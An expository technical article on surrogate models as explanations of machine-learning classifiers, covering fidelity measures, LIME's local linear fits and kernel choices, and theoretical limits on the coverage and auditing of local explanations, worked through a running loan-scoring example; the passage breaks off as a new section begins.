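# Surrogate models as global explanations: why LIME's local fits do not describe a whole model, and what SHAP summaries add

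## Surrogate models, fidelity and the difference between local and global explanation

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Engineers use surrogates to stand in for slow simulations. In machine learning, the complicated model is typically a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, and no one can follow its calculations. A person can read a short formula or a small decision tree that returns nearly the same outputs, and the hope is that reading it will show how the complicated model behaves. Researchers have used surrogates to explain trained networks since at least the mid-1990s, and two later methods have made explanations of this general kind routine. LIME fits a linear surrogate around one prediction at a time. SHAP divides one prediction among the input features using a formula from game theory. Both methods start from single predictions,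 but many of their users want to understand the model as a whole, and it is far from obvious that explanations of single predictions add up to that.

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) gives the example of a model that decides on loans from an applicant's age, income and debt-to-income ratio. Suppose that the model returns a score, that the bank lends whenever the score is above zero, and that the supplier who sold the bank the model keeps its workings secret. The bank can still enter any applicant, real or invented, and read the score. A model that can be examined only in this way is a black box, and an explanation method that needs only inputs and outputs is model-agnostic. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, defended this restriction partly on the ground that such a method will also work on future classifiers.

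The decision boundary of f is the set of applicants at which the decision flips, here those with a score of exactly zero. With three features, it is a surface in three-dimensional space and need not be flat. To make a surrogate g, the bank assembles a set of applicants, runs f on each, and fits a simple model to the resulting scores, without using records of who repaid their loans.

### Fidelity and accuracy

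Fidelity is the closeness with which g reproduces f over a stated set of inputs. Where the outputs are scores, the usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − (mean of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

with the mean and the variance taken over the same inputs. It equals 1 when g matches f exactly and 0 when g does no better than a constant set at f's average, and it goes below zero when g does worse than that constant. Where the outputs are classes, the natural measure is label agreement. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, defined fidelity in just this way, as the percentage of test examples on which a decision tree and the network behind it give the same class. Other measures are in use, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists F1 scores, mean squared error and correlation among them. Even the direction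 of the scale can vary. In *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025), "global fidelity" is the mean squared difference between g and f, so that a lower figure is the better one.

These measures all compare the surrogate with the model, whereas accuracy compares it with the true outcomes for the applicants. Either score can be higher. When Craven and Shavlik extracted a tree from a network that diagnosed heart disease, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1 percent of test cases and with the correct diagnosis on 81.8 percent. On a task about promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, their tree agreed with the network on 85.7 percent of cases and with the correct answer on 87.6 percent.

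*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports a starker case, in which a small network predicts medical insurance costs. The network reached an R² of 0.87 against the real costs, and an ordinary linear regression reached 0.78. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs reproduced them with an R² of 0.92 but reached only 0.67 against the real costs. Despite its close fit to the network, the surrogate had not captured what made the network accurate. The size of the gap between the two linear models may be peculiar to this network, though. If both are fitted by least squares to the same customers, they can differ only where the network's errors follow a linear trend in the inputs, and a well-trained network should have little such trend.

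Fidelity does not depend on whether the model's predictions are correct, which is an advantage for some purposes. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write surrogates for 32 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. The surrogates reached a mean R² of 0.976 without using any patient's actual outcome. Liu and Yang had planted a flaw, such as a reversed risk factor, in 24 of the models. A faithful surrogate of a flawed model has to contain the flaw, which is what an auditor wants. The surrogates were also long, with a median of 128 terms, and it is unclear how much a clinician could learn by reading one.

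### One surrogate, several fidelities

A function small enough to check by hand brings out what the two main measures do. Let

f = x1 + x2 + 3·x1·x2

where x1 and x2 vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and let a positive score again mean "lend". The terms x1 and x2 are main effects, since each depends on one feature alone. The term 3·x1·x2 is an interaction: how much the score gains from a rise in x1 depends on the value of x2.

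Over the whole square of possible inputs, the linear surrogate with the smallest squared error is g = x1 + x2. The product x1·x2 averages to zero and is uncorrelated with either feature, so a linear model cannot capture any of it. Each feature has variance 1/3. The product has variance 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and its coefficient of 3 multiplies that variance by 9, giving 1. So f has variance 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 5/3, the part that g misses has variance 1, and R² = 1 − 1/(5/3) = 0.40.

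Measured by label agreement, g looks much closer to f. The boundary of g is the diagonal x1 + x2 = 0. The boundary of f is the hyperbola (x1 + 1/3)(x2 + 1/3) = 1/9, which has two branches. One passes through the centre of the square and bends away from the diagonal on both sides. The other cuts off a pocket in the corner where both features are strongly negative, and f is positive again inside it. The two models disagree in this pocket (area 0.179) and in the two wedges between the diagonal and the central branch (area 0.321 each). These regions cover 0.821 of a total area of 4, or 20.5 percent, so f and g have the same sign on about 79 percent of the square (exactly 5/6 − (ln 2)/18).

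So the same surrogate misses three-fifths of the variance but gets about four in five decisions right. The measures differ because R² depends on the size of each error, while label agreement depends only on whether f and g fall on the same side of the decision boundary. At the corner (1, 1), f is 5 and g is 2. This error of 3 lowers R² considerably but doesn't affect agreement, since both scores are positive. At (0.5, −0.4), f is −0.5 and g is 0.1, so an error of only 0.6 reverses the decision. The measures also have different baselines. Since f is negative on about 62 percent of the square, a surrogate that refuses everybody already agrees with f 62 percent of the time, which makes 79 percent less impressive, while its R² cannot rise above zero. The problem gets worse when one class is rare, and *Unifying VXAI* notes that some researchers therefore compute fidelity separately for each class.

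Both figures, moreover, belong to the whole square. Here is the same g, unaltered, on parts of it:

| Inputs | R² of g | Agreement on sign |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.40 | 79% |
| Both features positive | 0.09 | 100% |
| Features of opposite sign | −0.66 | 68% |
| Both features negative | −8.60 | 82% |

The mean squared error is exactly 1 in every row, but the variance of f changes. Where both features are negative, the variance is only about 0.10, so the error is about ten times the variance. A bank could truthfully report either "R² 0.40" or "100 percent agreement" for this surrogate, but a reader who did not know which applicants the figure covered would learn almost nothing from it.

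The same thing happens with real data. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices using only the middle 80 percent of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. Fidelity was about 0.65 in that middle range and in the top tenth of incomes, but 0.289 in the bottom tenth. A surrogate can be right on average and still be wrong in some regions, and in practice people report the average. Ribeiro and colleagues' remark that global fidelity would imply local fidelity therefore holds only for a surrogate that is right everywhere. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) accordingly define the task partly by its "use set", the inputs over which the surrogate has to be faithful, and ask that the use set be stated alongside every fidelity score.

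### Local and global

A local explanation describes the model's behaviour at or near one input, while a global explanation describes it over the whole distribution of inputs. For surrogates the difference is a matter of degree and depends on the set of inputs used to fit and test g. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, call the extent of that set "coverage". They drew circles of decreasing radius around one input to a neural network and fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier, inside each. As the circle shrank, the surrogate agreed with the network more often, and one feature's coefficient changed from positive to negative.

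The same is true of the running function f. When refitted only to inputs where both features are positive, the best linear surrogate is 2.5·x1 + 2.5·x2 − 0.75, with an R² of 0.94. Where both are negative, it is −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 0.75, so a rise in either feature lowers the score. These two fits and the global fit are compatible because they describe f over different inputs. A narrower region usually makes a simple surrogate more faithful, but Poyiadzi and colleagues add that a perfect fit to a tiny region would be of little use.

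### Three things called a global explanation

"Global explanation" is a loose term for methods that answer different questions. *Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists global surrogates, feature importance scores and prototypes (representative data points) together. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that an explanation is a summary statistic of a function, as a mean is a summary statistic of a dataset, and that it is useful only to someone who knows which question it answers.

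A global surrogate g is meant to predict what the model f will do with any applicant. To predict the class, g has to mimic f's decision boundary, because wherever the two give different classes, g has misplaced the boundary. Predicting the score is harder, because g then has to match f's output for every applicant and not only the side of the boundary the applicant falls on.

A ranking of features shows which inputs affect f most, but it can be correct and still leave the boundary entirely undetermined. For example, the model −f reverses every decision f makes about an applicant, yet any ranking by the size of the features' effects is the same for both models.

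Koriche and Bounia's own proposal is of this kind, although it selects a set of features instead of ranking them. They draw one input at random and another with the same values on the chosen features, then calculate how often f gives both the same label. They work with discrete features, but the calculation also works for the running function. The chance of a match is 53 percent when the inputs need not share any values, 63 percent when they must share x1, and 100 percent when they must share both features. Any function of x1 and x2 would give 100 percent in the last case. Koriche and Bounia distinguish their explanations, which are meant to find the features that determine a classifier's predictions, from surrogates, which are meant to recover the classifier itself.

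Representative cases show what f does with typical inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested a global view in which the user inspects a handful of well-chosen predictions together with their local explanations. Even if every case is accurate, the user still has to guess what f does between them. A rule can remove the guesswork, for example by giving a new applicant the same decision as the most similar case on the list. But the list and the rule together form a surrogate, whose decision boundary may differ from f's. *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) selects prototypes to explain classifiers on six benchmark datasets and measures the fidelity of the resulting surrogate. Without such a rule, neither cases nor rankings have to reproduce f's boundary.

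### Who needs which

For banking, *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, September 2025), which the Bank for International Settlements published as the authors' own views, assigns global explanation mainly to model developers, validators and regulators, and local explanation mainly to individual customers, for instance in credit decisions. A refused mortgage applicant can use the information that the loan would have been approved with 15 percent less debt, but a validator has to judge whether the model is sound for everyone the bank will apply it to.

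The division is a sensible rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. An applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know how the model treats other people, and a regulator settling one complaint wants to know about one decision. The ambiguity of "global" is a more awkward problem, because the word can refer to a ranking of features or to a description of the model's decision boundary. The paper's example of a supervisor's question for SHAP is which factors contributed most to applicants' credit scores in general, which calls for a ranking. The paper also cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which feature importance and SHAP were the methods most widely used by British financial firms. A validator who wants to know how the model will treat some unusual group of borrowers needs to know where the boundary lies, which a ranking does not show.

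Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also list "inability to generalise" among the known limitations of explanation techniques, meaning that an explanation may not hold for a broader population or dataset. They apply this warning to global techniques as well as local ones, since a global summary can also fit its data badly. The table above shows this failure for a surrogate, where g is relied on for one set of applicants after its fidelity was established on another.

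## How LIME fits a linear model around one prediction

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a new linear surrogate for each prediction a user asks about, rather than one surrogate for every applicant. It fits the surrogate to synthetic inputs, giving the most weight to those that resemble the input in question, and presents the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

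### The 2016 algorithm

LIME first translates the input x into a version that a person can read, x′. The features of x′ need not be the ones that f uses. A text classifier may use word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), while x′ is a string of ones and zeros showing which words are present in the document. For a photograph, the ones and zeros stand for superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), and a zero means that the patch is greyed out. Ribeiro and colleagues call x′ the interpretable representation.

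LIME then perturbs x′ by switching some of its ones to zeros, choosing at random how many ones to keep and which. It converts each perturbed version z′ back into an ordinary input z, such as the original document with some words deleted, and runs f on it. The output f(z), which for a classifier is the probability of one class, becomes the label for fitting the surrogate. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

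Each sample has a weight that shrinks with its distance D from x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

This is the exponential kernel, with width σ. A sample at distance σ counts 37 percent as much as x itself, and one at distance 2σ counts 2 percent as much. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and straight-line distance for images.

The surrogate is linear, g(z′) = w·z′, and its loss is the weighted squared error:

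L(f, g, π) = sum over the samples of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The full objective adds a penalty Ω for complexity:

explanation of x = the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

In the 2016 version, Ω is zero for a surrogate with at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite for any other, so the user never has to read more than K coefficients. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long. LIME therefore selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the surrogate on the selected features by least squares.

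Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of held-out posts correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave prominent weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because a feature that matters across the data may not matter near x, and vice versa. They added that if f is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the perturbed samples and showing the user that estimate.

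"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tests faithfulness by measuring how many of the features a model uses appear in LIME's explanations. The models were logistic regressions and decision trees that used no more than ten features for any one prediction. On average, the explanations included more than 90 percent of those features. This is good evidence that LIME finds the features a model uses, but an explanation could get a perfect score even if every coefficient had the wrong sign.

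### The local fit on the running function

The arithmetic is simplest if the surrogate uses x1 and x2 directly, without the ones and zeros. Suppose too that the samples lie evenly over a square box of half-width r around an applicant at (a, b), all with equal weight. Writing x1 = a + u and x2 = b + v gives

f = (a + b + 3ab) + (1 + 3b)·u + (1 + 3a)·v + 3·u·v

Over the box, the product u·v averages to zero and is uncorrelated with u and with v, so least squares recovers every term except the last. The fitted slope is 1 + 3b on x1 and 1 + 3a on x2, so the slope on each feature depends on the applicant's value of the other feature.

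The fidelity follows from the variances. Both u and v have variance r²/3, so the linear part has variance A·r²/3, where A = (1 + 3a)² + (1 + 3b)². The term that the surrogate misses has variance 9 × (r²/3)² = r⁴. Hence

R² = A / (A + 3r²)

| Centre of the box | Half-width r | Slopes on x1 and x2 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.99 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.2 | −0.5 and −0.5 | 0.81 |
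| (−1/3, −1/3) | any | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.40 |

The bottom row is the global fit, since a box of half-width 1 around the origin is the whole square. The first two rows have the same slopes as the earlier fits to whole quarters of the square, so the slope on x1 again changes sign between them. If a bank told both applicants that a higher x1 helps their score, it would be wrong about one of them, whose score a higher x1 hurts.

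At (−1/3, −1/3) the linear surrogate explains none of the variance, and shrinking the box does not improve the fit. The applicant at this point has a score of −1/3, and the bank refuses the loan. Changing either feature alone does not change the score, so slopes of zero are in a sense correct. But raising both features by more than 1/3 turns the refusal into an approval, and so does lowering both by more than 1/3, which a linear explanation cannot show.

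As in the earlier table, the variance of f differs from place to place, but the size of the error does not. The root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical gap between surrogate and model in units of the score, is r² wherever the box is centred, or 0.04 when r is 0.2. Anyone comparing published fidelity figures needs to distinguish RMSE from the share of variance explained, because RMSE falls as the neighbourhood shrinks even where the surrogate explains none of the variance.

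### Kernel width and sampling

LIME's own sampling is much less local than this box. Laugel, Renard and colleagues point out in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018) that, for tabular data, the LIME library draws samples from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset, regardless of the applicant's position. Only the weights make the fit local, and the default kernel width is 0.75·√d for d features, or 1.06 for two.

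Suppose distances are measured in standard deviations and the kernel is the one the library uses, exp(−D²/(2σ²)). The weighted samples then form a normal cloud centred on (a, b)/(1 + σ²). At the default width, this centre is only 47 percent of the way from the average applicant to the applicant in question, and the fitted slopes are the ones that belong to this centre. For the applicant at (−0.5, −0.5), both fitted slopes are about +0.29, while the slopes of the running function f are both −0.5. The sign is right only for kernel widths below 0.71. A user who checked the surrogate's R² on its own weighted samples, which is about 0.10, would see that the fit is poor, but the coefficients alone don't show this.

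Laugel and colleagues describe this as a general tendency for globally influential features to hide locally influential ones. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on two interlocking crescents of points and used LIME to explain its predictions for three inputs in different places. The three surrogate boundaries had similar slopes, although the forest's own boundary ran in different directions near each input. They then drew points in a small sphere around each input and scored how well the surrogate separated the forest's two classes there, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 chance. Default LIME averaged between 0.64 and 0.89 on five datasets. A narrower kernel, tuned for each dataset, raised the score on the crescents from 0.89 to 0.96 but changed it by at most 0.03 on the other four.

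Their remedy was to search outwards from the input for the nearest point where f gives a different class, and then draw samples evenly from a sphere around that point. Scores rose on every dataset, to between 0.79 and 0.98. However, the explanation now describes the nearest stretch of decision boundary, which is slightly different from describing how f behaves at the applicant, though it may well be more useful to an applicant who was refused.

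LIME's coefficients can miss the local slope if the kernel is too wide and become unstable if it is too narrow. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter of an online textbook, Kopper simulated a black box in which one feature has a wave-shaped effect. At one point on the wave, the local slope was about −4.5. LIME recovered it with a kernel width of 0.08, but with a width of 2 it returned 0.64, roughly the slope of a line through the entire wave. In a second simulation, one of three features had a slope of 5 up to a threshold and no effect beyond it. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 gave the right local slope. Wider kernels gave slopes closer to the average over both parts, and narrower ones gave coefficients that varied widely from run to run.

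That leaves a usable range of widths, but Kopper could not always find one on real data. With a random forest that predicted daily bicycle hire in Washington, some days had a stable local explanation at intermediate widths. For other days, the selected features were unstable at small widths and became stable only once they matched those of the global surrogate, so an explanation may be stable because it is no longer local.

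In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) trace the failure of narrow kernels to the order of LIME's steps. LIME draws its samples before weighting them, so as σ shrinks, nearly all the weight falls on the input itself and the surrogate has nothing else to fit. On a wine dataset, a width of 0.1 made every feature's coefficient zero. Even at better widths, the surrogate's R² for two example wines never exceeded about 0.6. S-LIME instead draws samples from a distribution that narrows with σ. As σ goes to zero, its coefficients tend to the gradient, the list of slopes of f at x, which for the running function is (1 + 3b, 1 + 3a).

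This works for smooth models, but a random forest's output is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gaudel and colleagues concede that a very local explanation of a forest is correct but useless. The user has to choose a larger σ, and the explanation depends on that choice.

### What LIME's coefficients estimate

The original LIME approximates the model's gradient only in favourable cases. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the model f is linear, each coefficient is proportional to the corresponding slope of f, and features that f ignores get a coefficient of zero. But the constant of proportionality can differ between features. For f = 10·x1 − 10·x2, with eight further irrelevant features, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. When they changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second coefficient vanished, although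 f depends on x2 exactly as strongly as on x1.

That analysis used a simplified version of LIME. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) then studied the default code for tabular data. They found that, with this code, the kernel width cannot cause LIME to give a zero coefficient to a feature that a linear model uses, and they attributed their earlier result to the simplified version. However, other LIME settings can still produce a zero coefficient, and for non-linear models, changing the kernel width can still reverse a coefficient's sign.

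By default, LIME's code divides each numerical feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data, and the surrogate's inputs record only whether a sample falls in the same bin as x. Each weight in the explanation then applies to a condition such as "x1 is below −0.5". Two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if f gives them different predictions. Binning can also hide a feature's effect. For a linear model on evenly spread data, going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero for an input in the middle, because the model's average output over the middle bin equals its average over the rest.

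With bins, the distance counts how many features differ, and the kernel barely discriminates. At a width of 0.75·√d, a sample that shares no bin at all with x keeps 41 percent of the full weight, however many features there are. (Garreau and von Luxburg write the default width as √(0.75·d), which would make it 51 percent.) They show that when the width is large enough for all the weights to be effectively equal, the coefficient on feature j with p bins is

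p/(p − 1) · (average of f over samples in x's bin for feature j − average of f over all samples)

Both averages cover the full range of every other feature. So with a wide kernel, a feature's "local" coefficient depends on the applicant only through the applicant's bin for that feature. LIME also samples each feature independently, so the sample loses any correlations between features in the data.

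An applicant at (−0.75, −0.75) is in the lowest bin on both features. The running function gives a score of 0.19, an approval, because the product of two negative values is positive. With x2 held at −0.75, scores average 1.25 higher when x1 is in its lowest bin than when it isn't. But the formula for equal weights gives x1 a coefficient of 4/3 × (−0.75 − 0) = −1, and the default kernel width moves it only to −0.72. By symmetry, x2 gets the same coefficient. The interaction that decides the case has mostly averaged out, so each low value would lower the surrogate's score, to a total of about −1.1, even though the model approves the applicant because both values are low.

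This function is deliberately awkward, and binning does less harm when interactions are weak. Garreau and von Luxburg show that for an additive model, each coefficient depends only on that feature's own curve. Results for text and images are also more favourable. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the coefficients in closed form and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models the coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Integrated gradients average the slopes of f along a path from a baseline image to the actual one, so they still don't give the slope at the image itself.

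### Complex black boxes and more flexible surrogates

A linear surrogate should do worse as f curves more sharply within the neighbourhood. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, tested this by explaining neural networks with increasing numbers of hidden layers. With three or more hidden layers, the R² of linear LIME often fell below 0.2. They replaced the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree, which uses gradual transitions instead of yes-or-no splits so that training can adjust all the splits together. Its fidelity declined much less as the networks got deeper.

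A network can have many layers and still be nearly linear around most of its inputs, so depth does not fully explain how well a linear surrogate fits. In the main comparison, the black box always had four hidden layers, yet linear LIME's average R² ranged from 0.24 on handwritten digits to 0.89 on a diabetes dataset. The neural tree fit better on seven of the eight datasets, with the largest gap on Californian house prices (0.96 against 0.30). The linear surrogate fit better on house prices from Ames, Iowa (0.87 against 0.71).

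The surrogate's form is also only part of the problem. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos include GLIME, a variant that keeps the linear model but builds the kernel into the sampling distribution, much as S-LIME does. GLIME scored 0.91 on the Ames data and outperformed the neural tree on breast cancer too, by 0.83 to 0.79. It scored only 0.47 on the Californian prices, where the curvature evidently does matter.

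The results in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, by Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), roughly separate the benefit of better sampling from that of a nonlinear surrogate. Their method, HF-LIME, draws samples directly from a ball around the input and fits a surrogate made of hinge functions, which are flat up to a threshold and sloped beyond it. Its main result is a 32 percent lower RMSE, on average, than LEMON, an earlier method that samples the same way but fits a linear model. Compared with LIME itself, HF-LIME reduced RMSE by 65 percent and LEMON by 47 percent. Better sampling therefore cut the error by nearly half even with a linear surrogate.

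The tests covered five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. On the credit dataset, with 15 features, the RMSE of the predicted probability was as follows:

| Kernel width | Neural network: LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME | Random forest: LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.258 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.205 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
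| 2.9 (LIME's default) | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| 4.0 | 0.876 | 0.348 | 0.330 | 0.445 | 0.140 | 0.091 |

RMSE automatically falls as the neighbourhood shrinks, which explains some of the accuracy at narrow widths. Comparing methods at the same width is more reliable, and HF-LIME has the lowest error in every row.

A better local surrogate seems to stay accurate over a larger neighbourhood for the random forest, but hardly does for the neural network. On the forest, HF-LIME, which uses hinge functions, has about the same error at a very large width of 4.0 as LIME has at a very small width of 0.1. On the neural network, HF-LIME's error in the predicted probability rises from 0.009 in the smallest neighbourhood to 0.33 in the largest. Even the largest neighbourhood does not test global fidelity, because its points come from a ball around one applicant rather than from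 the population of applicants.

More flexible surrogates are also harder to read and can be less repeatable. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos reran each explanation on fresh samples, linear LIME's coefficients had an average similarity between runs of at least 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions. The neural tree's similarity fell to 0.82 on the digits.

A surrogate fitted only to samples from a neighbourhood cannot establish how the model behaves outside it, however well the surrogate fits. If two black boxes agree everywhere inside the neighbourhood and differ outside it, the samples have the same labels for both, so any method that uses only those samples returns the same surrogate for both. In the running example, a surrogate with an added x1·x2 term would reproduce f exactly over the whole square, however small the box it was fitted in. But this is only because f happens to follow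 one formula everywhere, which a user could not learn from the box.

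## Why accurate local fits cover so little of the input space

A local surrogate reveals more about the whole model when its neighbourhood contains more of the data. Maratea and Ferone (2021), in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models*, argue that the more irregular the model is, the smaller each neighbourhood has to be before a simple surrogate fits. In the worst case, the neighbourhood shrinks to a single point. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, formalised this trade-off in definitions and theorems.

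### Regions, loss and mass

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation of a classifier f at an input x as a pair (R, g), where R is a region containing x and g is a simple classifier that stands in for f inside R. Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors, gives both explicitly. R is a box in which f nearly always gives the same answer, and g is that answer. For a gradient explanation, R is implicitly a small ball around x, and g is a linear classifier. LIME's explanations have roughly the same form, but LIME does not define where R ends.

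Two quantities then describe the explanation:

local loss at x = probability that g(z) ≠ f(z), for z drawn from the data inside R

local mass at x = probability that z falls in R, for z drawn from all the data

Local loss is how often the surrogate and the model assign different labels to inputs in R. The locality of an explanation method is the smallest local mass it produces at any input.

For the running function f = x1 + x2 + 3·x1·x2, a box of half-width 0.2 around the applicant at (−0.5, −0.5) holds 4 percent of all applicants, so the local mass is 0.04. The local linear surrogate predicts refusal for everyone in the box, but f approves those in one small corner, so the local loss is 1.3 percent. The global surrogate x1 + x2 has a local mass of 1 and a loss of 20.5 percent.

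It is easy to make either local loss or local mass perfect by ignoring the other. If R contains only x, g can repeat f's decision on x with a local loss of zero, but the applicant learns nothing beyond the decision itself. If R contains every input, g has to approximate f everywhere, and if it did so accurately, the bank could use g instead of f. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat local mass as something to report rather than maximise.

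With two features, the bank hardly has to trade accuracy for coverage. The rule "approve" makes no mistakes in the quarter of the square where both features are positive. But a box of fixed width holds a smaller share of applicants with every feature added. If applicants are spread evenly across d features, a box of half-width 0.2 holds 0.2^d of them, which for ten features is about one in ten million.

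### Three nested spheres

A small box is no disaster if a larger one would serve as well. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed a case in which it would not. They spread the data evenly over three spheres with the same centre, a third on each, with radii 1 − α, 1 and 1 + β. The classifier is positive on the inner and outer spheres and negative on the middle one. Now take any point on the outer sphere, any ball that contains it, and any linear classifier on that ball. Their theorem, whose proof assumes at least five features, is that one of two things must be true:

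local loss ≥ 1/6, or local mass ≤ 3^(1−d)

A loss of 1/6 is a modest standard, since always answering "positive" gives a loss of 1/3 over all the data. Yet for d = 10, any linear explanation with a loss below 1/6 covers at most 1/19,683 of the data. For d = 50, the limit is about 4 × 10^−24, so if the dataset contained everyone alive, the region covered would almost certainly include only the person whose case is being explained.

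A linear classifier's flat boundary cannot follow the curve of the spheres. Every point on the middle sphere has a counterpart just outside it, on the outer sphere, with the opposite label. The classifier gets both right only if its boundary passes between them. With ten features, a plane that touches the middle sphere stays inside the outer one for only 0.14 degrees around the point of contact. Beyond that, both points in a pair lie on the same side of the plane, so the classifier mislabels one of them. On a wide patch of the two spheres, the plane separates so few pairs that the classifier mislabels at least a third of the points. These two spheres supply at least half of the data in the ball, which gives the lower bound of 1/6 on the error.

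To escape these errors, the patch has to be narrow in every direction along the sphere, and there are d − 1 such directions. Shrinking a patch to a third of its width in each of them leaves about 3^(1−d) of its area, which gives the bound its form. (The published proof contains a slip: it takes a 60-degree cap to hold no more than 3^(1−d) of a sphere, when it holds far more. But the gaps are so thin that the argument about twins also works on much narrower caps.)

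The inner sphere is needed because, without it, a ball centred close to the origin could contain the entire middle sphere and touch the outer one only at x. The constant answer "negative" would then fit almost perfectly over half of the data while being wrong about x itself.

It is less clear how much the theorem matters for real models, because the construction is extreme. For d = 10, the outer gap β is under three millionths of the radius, and the inner gap α is about 27 trillionths. Few practical classifiers are likely to change their answer twice over such a distance. The constructed classifier also has a short global description that explains every prediction, which is that it is positive unless the input's distance from the origin is close to 1. The theorem therefore rules out wide explanations only when they take the form of a linear classifier on a ball.

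### Checking explanations from a sample

Local mass also limits how well outsiders can check explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine a company that screens job applications and has an interest in making its explanations look fair. A group of applicants, or a charity acting for them, pools what the company told each person: the decision and the explanation (R, g). The auditor wants to estimate the share of people whose explanation has a local loss above some threshold γ. (An average loss would not do, since it could not distinguish terrible explanations for a few people from mediocre ones for many.)

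To catch a bad explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside its region, so that g's answers can be compared with the company's decisions. If the region has mass λ, one applicant in 1/λ falls inside it. The natural method is to set aside half of the sample and use it to test the explanations given to the other half. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this works with a sample of roughly

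1/ε₂² + 1/(λ·γ²·ε₁²)

up to logarithmic factors, where λ is the locality, ε₁ is the tolerance on the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance on the estimated share.

They also prove that no auditor can do much better in general. They construct classifiers for which a handful of observations in a region carries no information about whether its explanation is good, so an auditor gains nothing by pooling observations from many regions with too few applicants to judge individually. For any auditor and almost any data distribution, there is some classifier and set of explanations for which the auditor will be wrong at least a third of the time, unless the sample exceeds a bound that grows almost as fast as 1/λ. The explanations in this construction are the simplest possible, each giving a constant answer within a box.

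With tolerances of 0.01 and the constants in the proof, a locality of 3^−49 requires a sample of more than 10^18 people. At a locality of 3^−9, the lower bound rules out only samples smaller than a few hundred. The formula for the split-sample method, with a threshold γ of 1/3, gives nearly two billion, and the two results don't settle how many people between those figures an auditor would need. The lower bound also applies to the worst-case classifier, and an ordinary credit model may be much easier to check.

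A larger limitation is that this auditor sees only sampled people. The bank in the running example can choose its own test cases inside R. About 740 random cases there are enough to estimate the local loss to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, regardless of the number of features or the size of the region. The cases have to resemble the real applicants in that region, which is easy to arrange for evenly spread features and harder for real ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. More access would make an explanation that covers one applicant in 20,000 easier to verify, but the explanation would not cover any more applicants.

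Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that the region each explanation covers is tiny for images, because nobody would expect the linear classifier implied by one photograph's explanation to work on other photographs. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They think Anchors can give explanations worth auditing on tables with few features, since it searches for boxes that cover a large share of the data. Their framework does not cover SHAP, because a list of SHAP values does not specify a region or a classifier to test.

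### Counting the patches

If one local explanation covers little, a user might still hope to cover the whole model with many of them. The running function makes it possible to count how many. Suppose that the d features come in pairs and that the model adds up d/2 independent copies of the function:

F = (x1 + x2 + 3·x1·x2) + (x3 + x4 + 3·x3·x4) + …

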